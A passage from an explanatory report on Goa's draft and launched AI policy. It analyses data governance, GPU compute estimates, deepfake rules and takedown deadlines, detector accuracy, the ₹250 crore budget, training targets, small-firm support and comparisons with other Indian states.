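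A State Chief Data Officer, at the rank of joint secretary or above, would run the Kosh, set the rules for sharing and oversee compliance with the DPDP Act across all departments. The draft also assigns administration of the Kosh to the IT department, so the two roles overlap. The officer would be under pressure to publish data, because the draft measures success partly by the number of datasets that innovators use and has no target for preventing re-identification. An outside statistician with the power to block a release would be a useful check.

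The budget lines include "privacy-preserving data enclaves", secure systems in which researchers can analyse records without taking copies away. Health data belong in these enclaves, where researchers could still find out which villages have the most tuberculosis, and staff could check the results before they left the system.

### About 100 GPUs

Goa would get its GPUs through the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (a central government research body), the IndiaAI Mission and cloud companies. The draft reasonably argues against buying them because the state would have to maintain machines that soon become obsolete. Startups, researchers and government agencies would get cheaper access.

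The table gives a rough estimate of what 100 GPUs could do. Training a model takes about 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations, where *N* is the number of adjustable values (parameters) in the model and *D* is the number of tokens (word fragments) it is trained on. The estimate assumes that each GPU completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is reasonable for a good recent chip, and that all 100 work together without delays.

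| Task | Operations | Time on 100 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Adapt an 8-billion-parameter model with about 92,000 examples, read twice | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 2 minutes |
| Train the same model further on 1 billion tokens of Konkani | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 20 minutes |
| Train a new model of that size on 15 trillion tokens | 7 × 10²³ | 7 months |
| Complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ | 79 years |

The first row uses the size of the Don Bosco training set and assumes 500 tokens per example. Real projects need many attempts and lose time coordinating the chips, but even ten times these figures would be manageable for the first two tasks. Konkani text would probably run out long before computing power, so spending on recording and checking Konkani would probably improve the language model more than spending on extra GPUs.

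Training a new general-purpose model of moderate size would occupy every machine for most of a year. Training one with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for a "frontier" model under California's 2025 AI safety law, is far beyond their capacity. Goa doesn't need to train either kind of model. Answering questions takes much less computing than training, so a few GPUs could run a modest chatbot for the whole state.

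The cost also looks affordable. At about ₹65 per GPU per hour, a subsidised price in the national pool, running 100 GPUs all year would cost roughly ₹5.7 crore. The infrastructure share of the policy's budget comes to about ₹50 crore over three years. Reserving all 100 GPUs would waste money if local demand were low, so the state would do better to pay only for the hours people use.

Timing is a bigger problem, because the GPUs are due only in the phase that starts in April 2028, after the Konkani model is supposed to be in use. A startup that needs computing power in 2027 will have to get it elsewhere. The Don Bosco researchers used GPUs from Modal, an American cloud company.

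### Sending data abroad

Renting computing power can mean sending personal data to another country. The DPDP Act generally allows this unless the central government restricts transfers to a particular place, and the 2025 rules let the central government set conditions on giving the data to foreign governments. Goa's draft also requires notice to the IT department and a written risk assessment before an AI system processes personal data outside India, and vendors must disclose the foreign locations they use.

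Notifying the IT department is a weaker requirement than getting its permission, because the draft gives the department no explicit power to refuse. The disclosure rule may have more effect. For example, a GoaOnline chatbot built in Panaji could send every question to a model in the United States, along with the name and income of the person asking. Officials who know this before signing the contract can demand that the vendor use a data centre in India or remove personal details before sending the questions.

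The draft goes further for health data, biometrics and children's data, calling for "selective data localisation", which normally means storing the data in India. It doesn't specify whether a foreign company could process the data abroad briefly to produce an answer. Storage in India also wouldn't fully protect data held by a company subject to another country's laws. American courts, for example, can order American firms to hand over data they hold overseas.

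This rule could affect schools first. Under the draft, pupils would get cheaper access to Google's Gemini and Anthropic's models, and they will type personal details into them. The state would need either contracts that keep those conversations in India or an exception to its rule on children's data.

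## Deepfakes: prevention, detection and help for victims

The draft policy devotes seven of its 43 pages to deepfakes, more than to any single public service. The software that could provide answers in Konkani on GoaOnline can also imitate a minister's voice. The Goan quotes Khaunte as saying that when a deepfake affects someone's life, "the government must have mechanisms for takedown, accountability, and victim support".

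### Why a tourist state worries about deepfakes

Of the deepfake risks in the draft, the most particular to Goa is a fabricated video of a crime or an unsafe beach, which could put off visitors before anyone checked it. The other risks apply to any Indian state: intimate images made without consent, false statements by election candidates, misrepresentation of local culture, fraud using cloned voices, and fake messages from police or health officials.

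The draft cites no Goan case of any of these, so its argument about tourism is a forecast. The IT department reasonably treats intimate images as the most urgent problem, since they harm a particular person as soon as they circulate. A visitor may discover such an image only after going home, so help has to be available remotely. The state tourism board would publish advice on scams and how to report them in Konkani, English, Hindi, Portuguese and Russian.

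### Bans and labels for the state's own content

Four bans cover state entities, publicly funded bodies and government vendors. None of them may:

- make or share synthetic media that invents a real person's words, actions or positions without that person's informed consent;
- use an AI-made voice or video of a public official, the police or a health authority, except in a clearly disclosed official campaign;
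- collect, use or license Goans' biometric data to train generative AI without explicit consent and compliance with the DPDP Act;
- run deepfake detection or surveillance tools that involve undisclosed mass processing of biometric data.

The last ban applies only to "undisclosed" practices, so a department could apparently scan everyone's face if it announced that it was doing so. The bans also don't cover political parties, although a party worker is more likely than a government department to fake a speech by a rival.

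Officials would have to put a visible label on any press release, video or ministerial statement that they produce or edit with generative AI. Read literally, the rule includes a press release whose grammar a chatbot corrected. Readers will stop noticing the label if it appears on almost everything, so the state would do better to keep it for invented voices, faces and scenes.

Government chatbots would have to identify themselves as AI at the start of every conversation, and could not pose as human officials. Vendors of generative AI would have to support metadata tags and watermarks (signals hidden in the output itself) for text, images, audio and video. Text is the hardest of these to watermark, because rewording a paragraph can remove the watermark.

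### How provenance marking works

Where technically feasible, AI-made government content would also carry a cryptographic mark. The draft suggests the standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media organisations. For a video from the Chief Minister's office, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The editing software writes a record, called a manifest, of how the office made the video, including any use of AI.
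2. The software calculates a hash of the video, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the content.
3. The office signs the manifest and the hash with a secret digital key. A certificate links that key to the office.
4. The software attaches the signed manifest to the video file.
5. A viewer's app recalculates the hash and checks the signature. If someone has replaced the soundtrack, the hashes no longer match and the app shows a warning.

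A valid mark shows who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but the signer could still have lied about what the video shows.

A missing mark doesn't prove that a file is real or fake. Many phones and cameras don't add one, social networks and messaging apps often remove it when they compress a file, and a screen recording doesn't copy it. A forger can also delete it. An unmarked video of the Chief Minister on WhatsApp could be ordinary footage, an official AI-assisted video that lost its mark, or a fake.

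The draft requires marks only on AI-made content, which is almost backwards. Someone who receives a video ordering people to leave the coast needs to know whether it came from the government. A genuine video filmed with an ordinary camera would have no mark. If the state signed all its videos, people could at least check the copies on official websites.

### The complaint route and the central deadlines

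Under the draft, the Goa State Cyber Cell would run a Deepfake Victim Support Desk. Victims could reach it through the national cybercrime helpline (1930) or the national reporting portal. Women officers would handle cases involving intimate images, and those victims would get legal aid and, where appropriate, counselling. No victim would have to reveal their identity publicly to get help.

The draft's deadlines are for the police, while the central rules set deadlines for the platforms:

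| Step | Time allowed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Cell acknowledges a complaint | 24 hours | Goa's draft |
| Cyber Cell asks the platform to remove the content | 48 hours | Goa's draft |
| Cyber Cell updates the victim on the investigation | 7 days | Goa's draft |
| Platform acts on a court order or an authorised officer's notice | 3 hours | Central rules |
| Platform acts on a complaint about nudity, sexual acts, impersonation or morphed images | 2 hours | Central rules |

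If the police and the platform each took all the time they are allowed, an image could stay online for 51 hours after the victim went to the police. If the victim complained directly to the platform, it should remove the image within two hours. The draft doesn't mention this rule, although helping victims use it may be the most valuable thing the desk could do on the first day.

The draft also gets the date of the three-hour rule wrong. It cites an amendment of November 2025, but Digital India's *Government notifies amendments to Rule 3(1)(d) of the IT Rules, 2021* describes that amendment as adding safeguards to the removal process. The central government introduced the three-hour limit on 10 February 2026, with effect from 20 February, according to Vikaspedia's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026*, a summary on a government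 information site. The previous limit was 36 hours. Telecomlive.in's *Social media firms must remove ‘unlawful, hurtful’ content within three hours* noted that the three-hour limit was not in the proposals the central IT ministry published in October 2025.

The same passage also refers mistakenly to "Significant Grievance Indicator provisions", apparently a wrong guess at the abbreviation SGI. In the central rules, SGI stands for "synthetically generated information", meaning realistic artificial audio or images that people are likely to mistake for a real person or event. Goa's definition of a deepfake is wider because it includes text. This difference matters more for labelling than for removal, since the three-hour removal limit covers unlawful information of any kind.

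The November 2025 amendment still matters to the victim desk because it changed who can send a notice. Storyboard18's *Only joint secretaries and DIG rank officers can issue content takedown orders* reports that even sub-inspectors in state police forces could send one before then. Now a police notice must come from an officer of at least the rank of Deputy Inspector General, and a government department's notice must normally come from a Joint Secretary or equivalent (Press Information Bureau, 2025). An ordinary officer on the desk therefore cannot start the three-hour deadline. Someone senior has to be available at night and on Sundays, and the draft doesn't specify who.

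Under the draft, the state would measure the median time between a complaint and the takedown request. It should also measure how long the image takes to come down and whether copies reappear, because victims care more about those outcomes.

### What Goa can demand from platforms

A platform that ignores a valid notice about unlawful content risks losing its legal protection against liability for what its users post, so it has a strong reason to comply with a notice from an authorised Goan officer. The officer must explain the legal grounds in detail. The social network X went to court over removals, but the Karnataka High Court dismissed its petition in 2025, according to Newslaundry's *Amendments to IT Rules on content takedown orders set to kick in* (2025).

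Most of the draft's other plans for platforms are requests. The IT department would issue advisories asking them to review deepfakes faster during elections and festivals. It would also set up a Rapid Response Protocol, a "24-hour escalation pathway" between the department, the Cyber Cell and the platforms' safety teams. Those teams would have to agree to take part. "24-hour" could mean either a deadline or a service that runs day and night. A 24-hour deadline would conflict with the 48 hours the desk would have for the same intimate images.

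A State Directive on Synthetic Media, due in 2027, would set "specific obligations" for platforms operating in Goa. This contradicts the draft, which accepts that regulating platforms is the central government's job. Goa also has less need for such a directive because large platforms must already ask users whether an upload is AI-made, check the answer by technical means and label the content. The state has firmer control over accredited media, which would have to disclose their use of generative AI.

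The advisories would also cover deepfakes that target "tourism infrastructure", where misuse is most likely. Real footage of an event such as the December 2025 nightclub fire in Arpora, North Goa, which killed 25 people, can hurt bookings as much as a fake. An official under pressure from hotels might call such footage a deepfake, and the platform would have little time to check. Publishing the requests, with victims' details removed, would discourage this.

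The draft takes Kerala as its model for elections. The State Election Commission there required labels on AI-made content and removal within three hours during local polls. Goa's protocol is due in 2027 and could easily come after the state's next assembly election, which is due by about March of that year.

### Detection tools and police evidence

The IT department would buy or develop a detection tool for the police by 2027. It might be able to build on existing work. The central government has approved 13 deepfake detection projects, including tools called Saakshya and AI Vishleshak, according to IANS's *India Tightens Deepfake Rules, Trains 11 Lakh* (2026).

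Deepfake detectors do much worse on material from the internet than on older research datasets. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), Nuria Alina Chandra and colleagues tested detectors on images, audio and video that had circulated in 2024. Leading free detectors scored 45 to 50 per cent lower on a standard measure than they had on earlier tests. The best commercial video detector was right about 78 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 90 per cent for human forensic analysts. Australia's science agency, CSIRO, reported in 2025 that none of 16 leading detectors could reliably identify real-world deepfakes. Generators and detectors have changed since, so Goa would need new tests, including some on Konkani speech.

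Suppose police check 1,000 clips, of which 100 are fake, with a tool that is right 78 per cent of the time on both real and fake clips. It would flag 78 fakes and 198 genuine clips, so 72 per cent of the flagged clips would be genuine. If half the clips were fake, that share would fall to 22 per cent, which is still far too high for a criminal conviction to depend on the tool. A man filmed committing an assault could also use a false "deepfake" result in his defence.

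The tool could still help investigators decide which clips to examine first. Stronger evidence would come from the original phone, the account that posted the clip or another recording of the same event. India's evidence law requires a certificate, including a hash, for many electronic records. The certificate helps show that the copy in court matches the file the police collected, but not that the file is authentic.

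The draft classes deepfake detectors as high-risk when police use them to judge evidence or identify suspects. But it sets no minimum accuracy and doesn't require police to tell the defence how often the tool is wrong. The state also plans to publish a list of detection tools for residents and journalists. The list should show each tool's error rates, or people may treat an unreliable result from a free website as proof.

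The victim desk rarely needs a deepfake detector for intimate images. The two-hour rule covers nudity whether the image is real or AI-made, so officers can request removal without first checking which it is.

### What exists so far

The desk, the detection tool and the response protocol all have 2027 targets, and the state does not appear to have opened the desk yet. Before the policy's launch, Khaunte said Goa was working with the Data Security Council of India, an industry body, on a proposed "Deepfake Resilience Cell". NDTV's *In Final Stage, Under Review* reported that the cell was still being developed and would cover awareness, detection and training as well as complaints. The April draft doesn't mention this cell, whose work would overlap with the Cyber Cell's.

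Ordinary cybercrime policing has expanded in the meantime. In August 2026, police in South Goa district set up a cybercrime cell at every station and a district-level cell, according to Herald Goa's *South Goa Police Sets Up Cybercrime Cells at Every Police Station* (2026). These cells could take complaints from people who would rather speak to an officer than use a portal.

Police can already use several laws against people who make or spread deepfakes. The draft lists offences of identity theft, obscenity, cheating and defamation. It leaves out section 66D of the Information Technology Act, which punishes cheating by impersonation through a computer and clearly fits voice-cloning fraud. It also expects police to register criminal cases under the DPDP Act, but that Act provides for financial penalties imposed by the Data Protection Board, not criminal offences.

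Catching the culprits will often require help from other states. Rediff's *Goa Police Arrest 24 In Multi-State Cyber Fraud Crackdown* (2026) reported in November that Goa's police had arrested 24 people across 16 states in a three-month operation against cybercrime. The arrests were made in 37 cases involving more than ₹8.21 crore. Those totals don't show how many of the frauds used a cloned voice or face. The draft's annual Deepfake Harm Report would count cases by type of harm, platform and outcome, but the first is not due until 2028.

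## The October 2026 launch: budget, targets and changes from the draft

The state launched the policy on 22 October 2026, the first day of the Goa AI Tech Conclave, a two-day conference in Panaji. The early Konkani language model also came out at the conclave. A few days before the event, Khaunte said people were registering from across India, according to the Marathi newspaper Tarun Bharat (2026).

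In the draft, the IT department planned to wait until the policy's third year to host a "Goa AI Summit", to avoid "premature expenditure". The state held the conclave before the cabinet had approved the policy, though the conclave had a different name and may have cost much less than a summit.

On 26 October, Hindustan Times published Khaunte's plans under two themes: using AI in public services and turning local problems into opportunities for startups. Neither theme was new. According to ThePrint, he had told the assembly in March that he wanted to develop local talent and homegrown solutions, and that technology should work with people instead of replacing them. A government department could serve both aims by becoming a startup's first customer, and much of the policy's value to public services depends on whether that happens.

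### Cabinet approval and notification

The cabinet approved the policy and five flagship schemes on 20 November, 29 days after the policy's launch. Governments usually approve a policy before launching it. Until the approval, the policy was in effect a minister's proposal, although the cabinet had already approved the wider Goa AI Mission 2027, according to the draft.

It is not clear whether the state has since notified the policy, and several deadlines in the draft depend on the notification date. The policy would last three years from notification, and the State AI Action Plan, with its detailed targets, would follow within six months. If the state had notified the policy on the day the cabinet approved it, the plan would be due by 20 May 2027 and the policy would expire in November 2029. The budget covers three financial years and ends on 31 March 2029, so the policy would run for almost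 eight months without a budget of its own. A later notification would lengthen that gap.

Publishing the final text should be easy because the IT department is also the department issuing the policy. Under the Government of Goa's notification of 24 August, a policy does not count as fully uploaded to the state's online repository until the issuing department has sent it to the IT department. In May, the state's policy page offered the 43-page draft as a 311-megabyte download, which is very large for a document of that length. A smaller file would be easier for people reading on phones.

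News reports and the cabinet's press release describe the launched policy only in outline. Anyone hoping to benefit will need the full text. A startup, for example, needs to know the eligibility rules before it can decide whether to rent an office in Goa.

### What ₹250 crore has to pay for

The outlay is about ₹250 crore over three years from 2026–27, with ₹50 crore in the first year, Business Standard reported. The three-year total is roughly ₹1,700 for each resident counted in 2011. The first year's money is less than 0.2 per cent of the state's 2025–26 budget of about ₹28,000 crore.

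The draft gave no total cost, and it gave costs for only a few of its promises. The table below uses the draft's figures where they exist. For school labs, it uses the central government's grant for an Atal Tinkering Lab (a school workshop for electronics and robotics). For PhD students, it uses the standard national rate for junior research fellows.

| Promise in the draft | Assumption | Cost over three years |
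|---|---|---|
| Subsidy for small firms | 200 firms a year, each getting the ₹10 lakh maximum | ₹60 crore |
| Three research centres | ₹10 crore each over five years, spent evenly | ₹18 crore |
| AI labs in 50 schools | ₹20 lakh each | ₹10 crore |
| About 100 GPUs | One year at ₹65 per GPU per hour | ₹5.7 crore |
| PhD fellowships | 10 new fellows a year at ₹37,000 a month | ₹2.7 crore |
| Hackathon prizes | ₹10 lakh a year | ₹0.3 crore |
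| Total | | ₹96.7 crore |

These items would use about 39 per cent of the outlay, so the state can probably afford them. The rest has to cover every item without a stated cost, including subsidised offices, the seed fund for women-led startups and the training of tens of thousands of people.

The way the cabinet divided the money is harder to understand. According to its press release, training gets 60 per cent, or ₹150 crore, and startups and infrastructure get 20 per cent each, or ₹50 crore. If the help for small firms comes out of the startup share, a full subsidy programme would exceed that share by ₹10 crore before any startup received money. Training looks better funded. After paying for the school labs and fellowships, the state would have about ₹137 crore left, or about ₹27,000 for each person it plans to certify. Courses for teachers and officials will take part of that, but the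 central government already offers a free basic AI course.

More than half of the policy's money goes to courses, and none of the three budget shares is for public services, although Khaunte presented the policy largely as a plan for them. A hospital that wants triage software would presumably still have to request money through its own department's budget, as the draft provides. The infrastructure share may help indirectly by paying for computing power and data.

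The first year's ₹50 crore will also be hard to spend well. The financial year began in April, before the IT department had published the draft, so the money has to come from funds the legislature had already voted or from a supplementary grant. The Finance Department must then issue orders for each scheme. The cabinet approved the policy only 131 days before the end of the financial year, when unspent money normally lapses.

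The assembly election due by about March may shorten that period. Once the Election Commission of India announces the dates, its code of conduct stops ministers from announcing new grants or starting new schemes, though work that has already begun can continue. Before the last election, the Commission announced the dates on 8 January 2022. If it does the same in 2027, the IT department will have had seven weeks after cabinet approval to start its schemes. A sensible department would use that time to sign contracts for things it understands, such as school lab equipment, and leave the subsidies until later.

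That leaves ₹200 crore for the following two years. The legislature approves spending one year at a time, so the government elected in 2027 will decide how much of this money the policy gets.

### AI in schools

Schools are due to start AI training in the 2027–28 academic year, and up to 50 government schools would get AI labs. The draft was more specific about lessons. It proposed making AI a compulsory subject from Class VI to Class XII, roughly ages 11 to 18, with teaching material in Konkani, Marathi, Hindi and English.

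In 2025, Goa moved the start of the school year to April for most of these classes. If it keeps that calendar, the first lessons would be due less than five months after the cabinet approved the policy. The draft allowed until some time in 2027 to train the 500 teachers who are supposed to give them.

Five hundred teachers may be about the right number. Around 19,000 pupils take Goa's Class X examinations each year, which suggests about 130,000 pupils in the seven classes. Each trained teacher would have about 260 pupils, or six or seven groups of 40. If every group had 20 hours of AI a year, each teacher would teach it for about 130 hours a year, which a mathematics teacher could manage alongside their other lessons. The average is misleading, though, because a village school with 15 pupils in each class needs a trained teacher as much as a large school in Margao does.

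The National Council of Educational Research and Training, the central government's curriculum body, has prepared a 20-hour course in computational thinking and AI for Classes IX to XII, according to Pudhari News' *AI curriculum classes 9 to 12*. Goa could translate that course and concentrate on writing lessons for Classes VI to VIII.

The labs will reach fewer pupils than the lessons because the plan puts them only in government schools, while private bodies, many of them Catholic, run most of Goa's secondary schools with state aid. A reasonable argument for this is that government schools tend to have poorer pupils who are less likely to have a computer at home. The draft would build on existing Atal Tinkering Labs, and the IndiaAI Mission is paying for two further labs in Goa's vocational colleges.

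The draft's rule that labs can lose resources if companies don't adopt their work also covers school labs. The rule may suit university labs, but it makes no sense for 13-year-olds learning why a program mistakes a mango for a cashew apple, so the final text should exempt schools.

### Certifying 50,000 people by 2030

The launched policy's largest target is for 50,000 people to hold an AI certificate by 2030, about one for every 29 residents counted in 2011. If the state starts in April 2027 and has until the end of 2030, it will have to certify about 1,100 people a month, but the budget ends in March 2029.

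How difficult this is depends on what counts as a certificate. The Government of Goa's draft refers to "professionals" and names NASSCOM, the software industry's association, and NIELIT, a central training institute, as partners. The skills it lists include data annotation for Konkani and "agentic AI" (systems that plan and act on their own), and a course in these could take months.

The same draft makes every government officer take YUVA AI for All, a free national course that lasts about four and a half hours. If the IT department counted that course towards the 50,000 and treated all of the state's roughly 60,000 employees as officers, it could meet the target without training anyone outside the government. Nothing suggests that it intends to, but the Action Plan should rule this out by setting a minimum course length and requiring a supervised test. It would also help to publish how many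 people found work or a better-paid job within a year of getting the certificate.

Under the launched policy, at least a quarter of the people certified must be women and 30 per cent must be under 30. This is clearer than the draft's minimum of 20 per cent "women and youth", which could mean 20 per cent of each or of both together.

Both figures are still low. Because a young woman counts towards both, the state could meet them with 12,500 women under 30 and 2,500 men under 30, while the other 35,000 certificates went to men over 30. Women make up about half of Goa's population, and any programme that works through colleges will easily reach people under 30. Women who have left paid work and women in fishing and farming families will be harder to reach. The draft promised separate courses for fishing communities, farm workers, health staff and tourism gig workers, and the state would learn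 more from a target for each of those groups than from an overall quota.

### Help for small firms

The launched policy would reach up to 600 micro, small and medium enterprises (MSMEs). That is less than 1 per cent of Goa's MSMEs, which a national survey in 2015–16 estimated at about 70,000, nearly all of them micro firms. Indian law defines MSMEs by investment and turnover, and the upper limit on turnover is ₹500 crore, so the term covers both a beach shack and a fairly large hotel company.

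The number matches the draft's target of 200 firms a year for three years, but the help may have changed. Under the draft, a firm would go through two stages:

1. It attends a free workshop that identifies which of its problems AI could solve. No firm can get money without this.
2. It submits a plan for using AI, with defined results. If someone approves the plan, the state pays 25 per cent of the capital cost, up to ₹10 lakh.

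The firm would then report after 6 and 12 months, and would have to repay part of the subsidy if it had not used the system and had no good reason.

Business Standard's account of the launched policy lists free AI-readiness assessments for firms, subsidised advice, mentoring and data protection guidance, but does not mention a capital subsidy. The state may have dropped the subsidy, moved it into one of the five schemes that the cabinet approved, or kept it without publicising it. Firms cannot be sure of the money until the Finance Department issues an order.

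Dropping the subsidy might save less than the ₹20 crore a year in the table. A firm would have to spend ₹40 lakh to receive the full ₹10 lakh, far more than most micro firms could afford. A 20-room hotel in Calangute, for example, might learn at the workshop that it wastes a lot of food because it can't predict how many guests will eat breakfast. If it bought a forecasting system for ₹8 lakh, it would receive ₹2 lakh. If 200 firms each received that amount, the annual cost would be ₹4 crore.

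A capital subsidy is also an awkward way to pay for AI, because small firms mostly rent software by the month. The hotel might get help with a new server, which it doesn't need, but not with the subscription. If the state keeps the subsidy, it should let firms claim the first year's subscription.

There is good Indian evidence that advice can work if it goes beyond an assessment. *Does Management Matter?* (2013), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, reports an experiment in large textile plants near Mumbai. Consultants spent a month diagnosing problems at every plant, then four more months at some of them helping managers make the changes. In the first year, productivity at the plants that got the extra help rose by about 17 per cent compared with those that got only the diagnosis. Those firms had hundreds of workers and the advice was about management, so a guest house should not expect the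 same gain. But the result suggests that Goa should put its money into the mentoring and use the free assessment to choose whom to mentor.

The draft offers weaker evidence for its scheme. Its benchmark is a credit-scoring model that cut the time SIDBI, a state-owned development bank, needs to assess small firms' loan applications from weeks to hours. This shows that a bank can use AI to lend to small firms, but it has little bearing on whether the firms can use AI themselves.

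The guidance on data protection could be the most useful part of the policy if it comes soon enough. Every hotel and guest house in Goa keeps copies of its guests' identity documents, often in a filing cabinet or on someone's phone. The main duties of the DPDP Act start on 13 May 2027, and the maximum penalty for failing to protect personal data is ₹250 crore, equal to the policy's entire outlay. A regulator is unlikely to fine a guest house anything like that much, but owners will need simple instructions well before May. Those instructions need not be limited to 600 firms, since a leaflet costs almost nothing to copy.

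### Local problems as work for startups

The draft has a fairly complete plan for the idea Khaunte described in October. The annual contest to solve a department's problem would have clear criteria, and the state would publicly report the results of each pilot. A new state-owned non-profit company would run the contests with the IT department and Invest Goa, the state's investment agency. The draft also proposes a patent helpdesk and grants for researchers who file for intellectual property in tourism, farming or fisheries.

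The public reports on pilots are the best feature. Governments like to announce pilots but seldom explain why they ended. If the fisheries department tries an app that identifies fish from photographs and the crews stop using it after a week, the next startup should be able to find out why.

The hackathon, a contest in which teams build software over a few days, would offer small prizes, totalling ₹10 lakh. By comparison, a single startup in Karnataka can receive a grant of up to ₹1 crore under that state's deep-tech programme. Goa's whole startup share, about ₹50 crore over three years, would cover only 50 grants of that size. For most startups, a contract with a department would therefore be worth more than the prize.

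Goa is a small market. It has 191 village councils and 14 municipal bodies, so a company that sells them software for planning waste collection will soon run out of customers. The company can survive only by selling elsewhere, so the best problems for the contest are ones that Goa shares with other places. For example, a system that recognises rip currents off Candolim might also interest Kerala or Sri Lanka. Konkani services have a smaller market and will probably need public money for much longer.

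The draft reserves some government pilots for startups, but only those that its risk tiers class as low-risk. Many of the problems that matter most to residents, such as triage or deciding who gets a subsidy, are high-risk, and a five-person company may not be able to afford the documentation and audits they require. The state could pay for the first audit out of the startup share, which would keep the safeguards and let small companies compete.

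Goa already has targets for startups in general by 2028: 1,000 startups employing 10,000 Goans, with 100 of the startups raising venture capital and 50 working with the government, according to the Government of Goa's *Press Release Goa Startup Policy 2025*. The draft AI policy promises annual targets for AI startups and jobs but doesn't give the numbers. Without them, the state could count the same company as a success under both policies.

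### Attracting larger companies

The launched policy gives AI firms and startups fast-track registration. The draft promised a broader and fast "single-window clearance", in which a company deals with one office for all its state permits, with a chatbot to answer questions. The difference may only reflect a journalist's choice of words. If the offer did change, the new one is modest, because companies in India incorporate through a central ministry and Goa can speed up only its own registrations, few of which a software firm needs.

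The draft's most generous-looking incentive is a seven-year refund of the state's share of the goods and services tax (GST) for AI companies that open research centres with at least 50 Goan employees. The refund is probably worth much less than it sounds, because the state's share of GST goes to the state where the customer is. When a company in Goa sells software to a bank in Mumbai, Maharashtra gets that share. Exports carry no GST, so a research centre that works for a parent company in California, exactly the kind of investor the state wants, would have almost nothing to reclaim. A contribution to salaries or rent would be worth more to such a company, and its cost would be easier to predict.

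Seven years is also more than twice the policy's term, so a company deciding whether to move would want the promise in a Finance Department order that does not expire with the policy.

The draft would also help AI professionals from abroad get long-stay visas, but only the central government can issue these, so Goa's help amounts to a letter of support. Goa's main attractions for remote workers are the ones it already has. Meeting the target of five global AI companies by 2028 will depend more on whether those companies can find staff. The training money might help with that if it funds long courses as well as short ones.

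### The draft and the launched policy side by side

| Subject | Draft, April 2026 | Launched policy, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Ambition | "Responsible AI and Applied Innovation Hub" | India's AI capital |
| Money | No total | About ₹250 crore over three years, ₹50 crore in the first |
| Division of the money | Eight budget lines, almost all without amounts | 60% training, 20% startups, 20% infrastructure |
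| AI in schools | Compulsory in Classes VI–XII by 2027–28 | Training in schools from 2027–28 |
| School labs | 50 government schools | Up to 50 government schools |
| Certificates | 50,000 by 2030, at least 20% "women and youth" | 50,000 by 2030, at least 25% women and 30% under 30 |
| Small firms | 200 a year | Up to 600 |
| Help for small firms | Free workshop, then a 25% subsidy of up to ₹10 lakh | Free assessment, subsidised advice, mentoring and data protection guidance |
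| Company approvals | Single-window clearance | Fast-track registration |

The main numbers have hardly moved. The biggest change is that the policy now has a budget, which the draft badly needed.

The addition of "up to" is a smaller change that could matter. The draft set targets of 50 schools and 200 firms a year, so the department would have missed them by doing less. If the final text makes these numbers upper limits, the state could equip 20 schools and advise 150 firms and still meet its commitment. The Action Plan can correct this by setting a minimum for each year.

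The budget sets aside no separate share for safety checks, which is a better reason for concern than the wording of the reported ambition. That wording leaves out the draft's word "responsible", but this is weak evidence of a change in priorities because reporters tend to pick the boldest phrase in a speech.

### How Goa compares with other states

Maharashtra's cabinet approved an AI policy in 2026 with much larger figures than Goa's, including an investment target of Rs 100 billion (Indian Infrastructure, *Maharashtra approves AI policy with Rs 100 billion investment target*). In August, the central Indian state of Chhattisgarh approved a Rs 500 crore AI mission (IANS, *Chhattisgarh Cabinet Approves Rs 500 Cr AI Mission, BEML Plant*, 2026).

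| | Goa | Maharashtra | Chhattisgarh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents in 2011 | 1.46 million | 112 million | 25.5 million |
| Money | ₹250 crore of state spending | ₹10,000 crore of investment | ₹500 crore for the mission |
| People to train | 50,000 | – | 600,000 students and 150,000 government employees |
| Research centres | Three (draft) | Six, and five "innovation cities" | Five, and 100 data labs |
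| Business target | Five global companies (draft) | 150,000 jobs | More than 300 startups |

Goa's budget can be compared with Chhattisgarh's, but not with Maharashtra's ₹10,000 crore, which is a target for investment in the sector, most of it presumably from companies. Chhattisgarh's mission has twice as much money as Goa's policy for about 17 times as many people, so Goa's budget per resident is nearly nine times as large.

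Some of that difference is unavoidable. A chatbot or language model costs about as much to build for one million people as for 25 million, so a small state that wants its own will always pay more per user. This is a good reason to borrow what other states have already built and spend Goa's money on Konkani, which few others will pay for.

Goa's training target is moderately high for its population. It equals 3.4 per cent of the residents counted in 2011, compared with 2.9 per cent for Chhattisgarh's target. Telangana plans to train 500,000 people by 2027, or about 1.4 per cent of its population.

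The research centres look overambitious. Goa would have half as many as Maharashtra, with little more than a hundredth of the population. Each would get an average of ₹2 crore a year, enough for a small team and some equipment. To keep its funding, each would have to produce at least three AI systems a year that a company or government uses, which leaves less than ₹70 lakh per system. These terms would push the centres towards quick projects such as chatbots and away from those that need long trials, such as software for reading scans. Under the draft, any research that nobody had published or adopted within two years would also be publicly named. One well-funded centre for coastal and tourism work would probably achieve more than three small ones, and the hospitals could test software that others have developed.

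On 28 October, six days after Goa's launch, Maharashtra announced the three committees that will run its AI policy. Their work includes coordinating projects that involve several departments, arranging partnerships with AI companies and reviewing progress every quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Maharashtra Govt Sets Up 3-Tier Panels to Oversee AI Policy, Approve Incentives* (2026). Free Press Journal reported that the state will also have an online portal to help departments adopt AI.

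Goa's draft also has a quarterly review, by the AI Advisory Council, but it is vaguer about applications for money. A small firm gets its subsidy once its plan has been approved, but the draft does not say who approves it. Maharashtra has separate committees for assessment and approval, which make it harder for a single official to favour a friend's company. For a state of Goa's size, two or three named officials and a deadline for their decision would be enough.

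### What critics of the draft had asked for

The policy now has the budget that Lourenco's resolution called for in March, and that budget is probably adequate for training. According to the Goa Legislative Assembly's record, the resolution also called for jobs for young Goans. The reported targets are weaker on employment because they count certificates rather than jobs.

The startups that met officials in April can now compete for a ₹50 crore share of the funding, though small firms could use it up first. Goa Plus News reported that the Goa AI Mission had already launched a hackathon by the time of the meeting, so the startups had some reason to want support beyond prizes.

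The Goan doubted in a May editorial that the state could carry out its plans. Funding resolves only part of that doubt, because the state also needs people who can judge a vendor's claims, run a fair contest and visit 200 small firms a year. The IT department would have to find them during an election season. It could start with a smaller programme, perhaps 50 firms and 10 schools in the first full year, and publish the results before expanding.

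## AI systems already bought or in use

While the IT department was finishing the AI policy, other departments were already using AI. By August 2026, they were using cameras to fine drivers at 26 junctions and software to screen chest X-rays in public hospitals and health centres. The Tourism Department had also invited companies to bid for an AI platform.

### How the traffic cameras fine a driver

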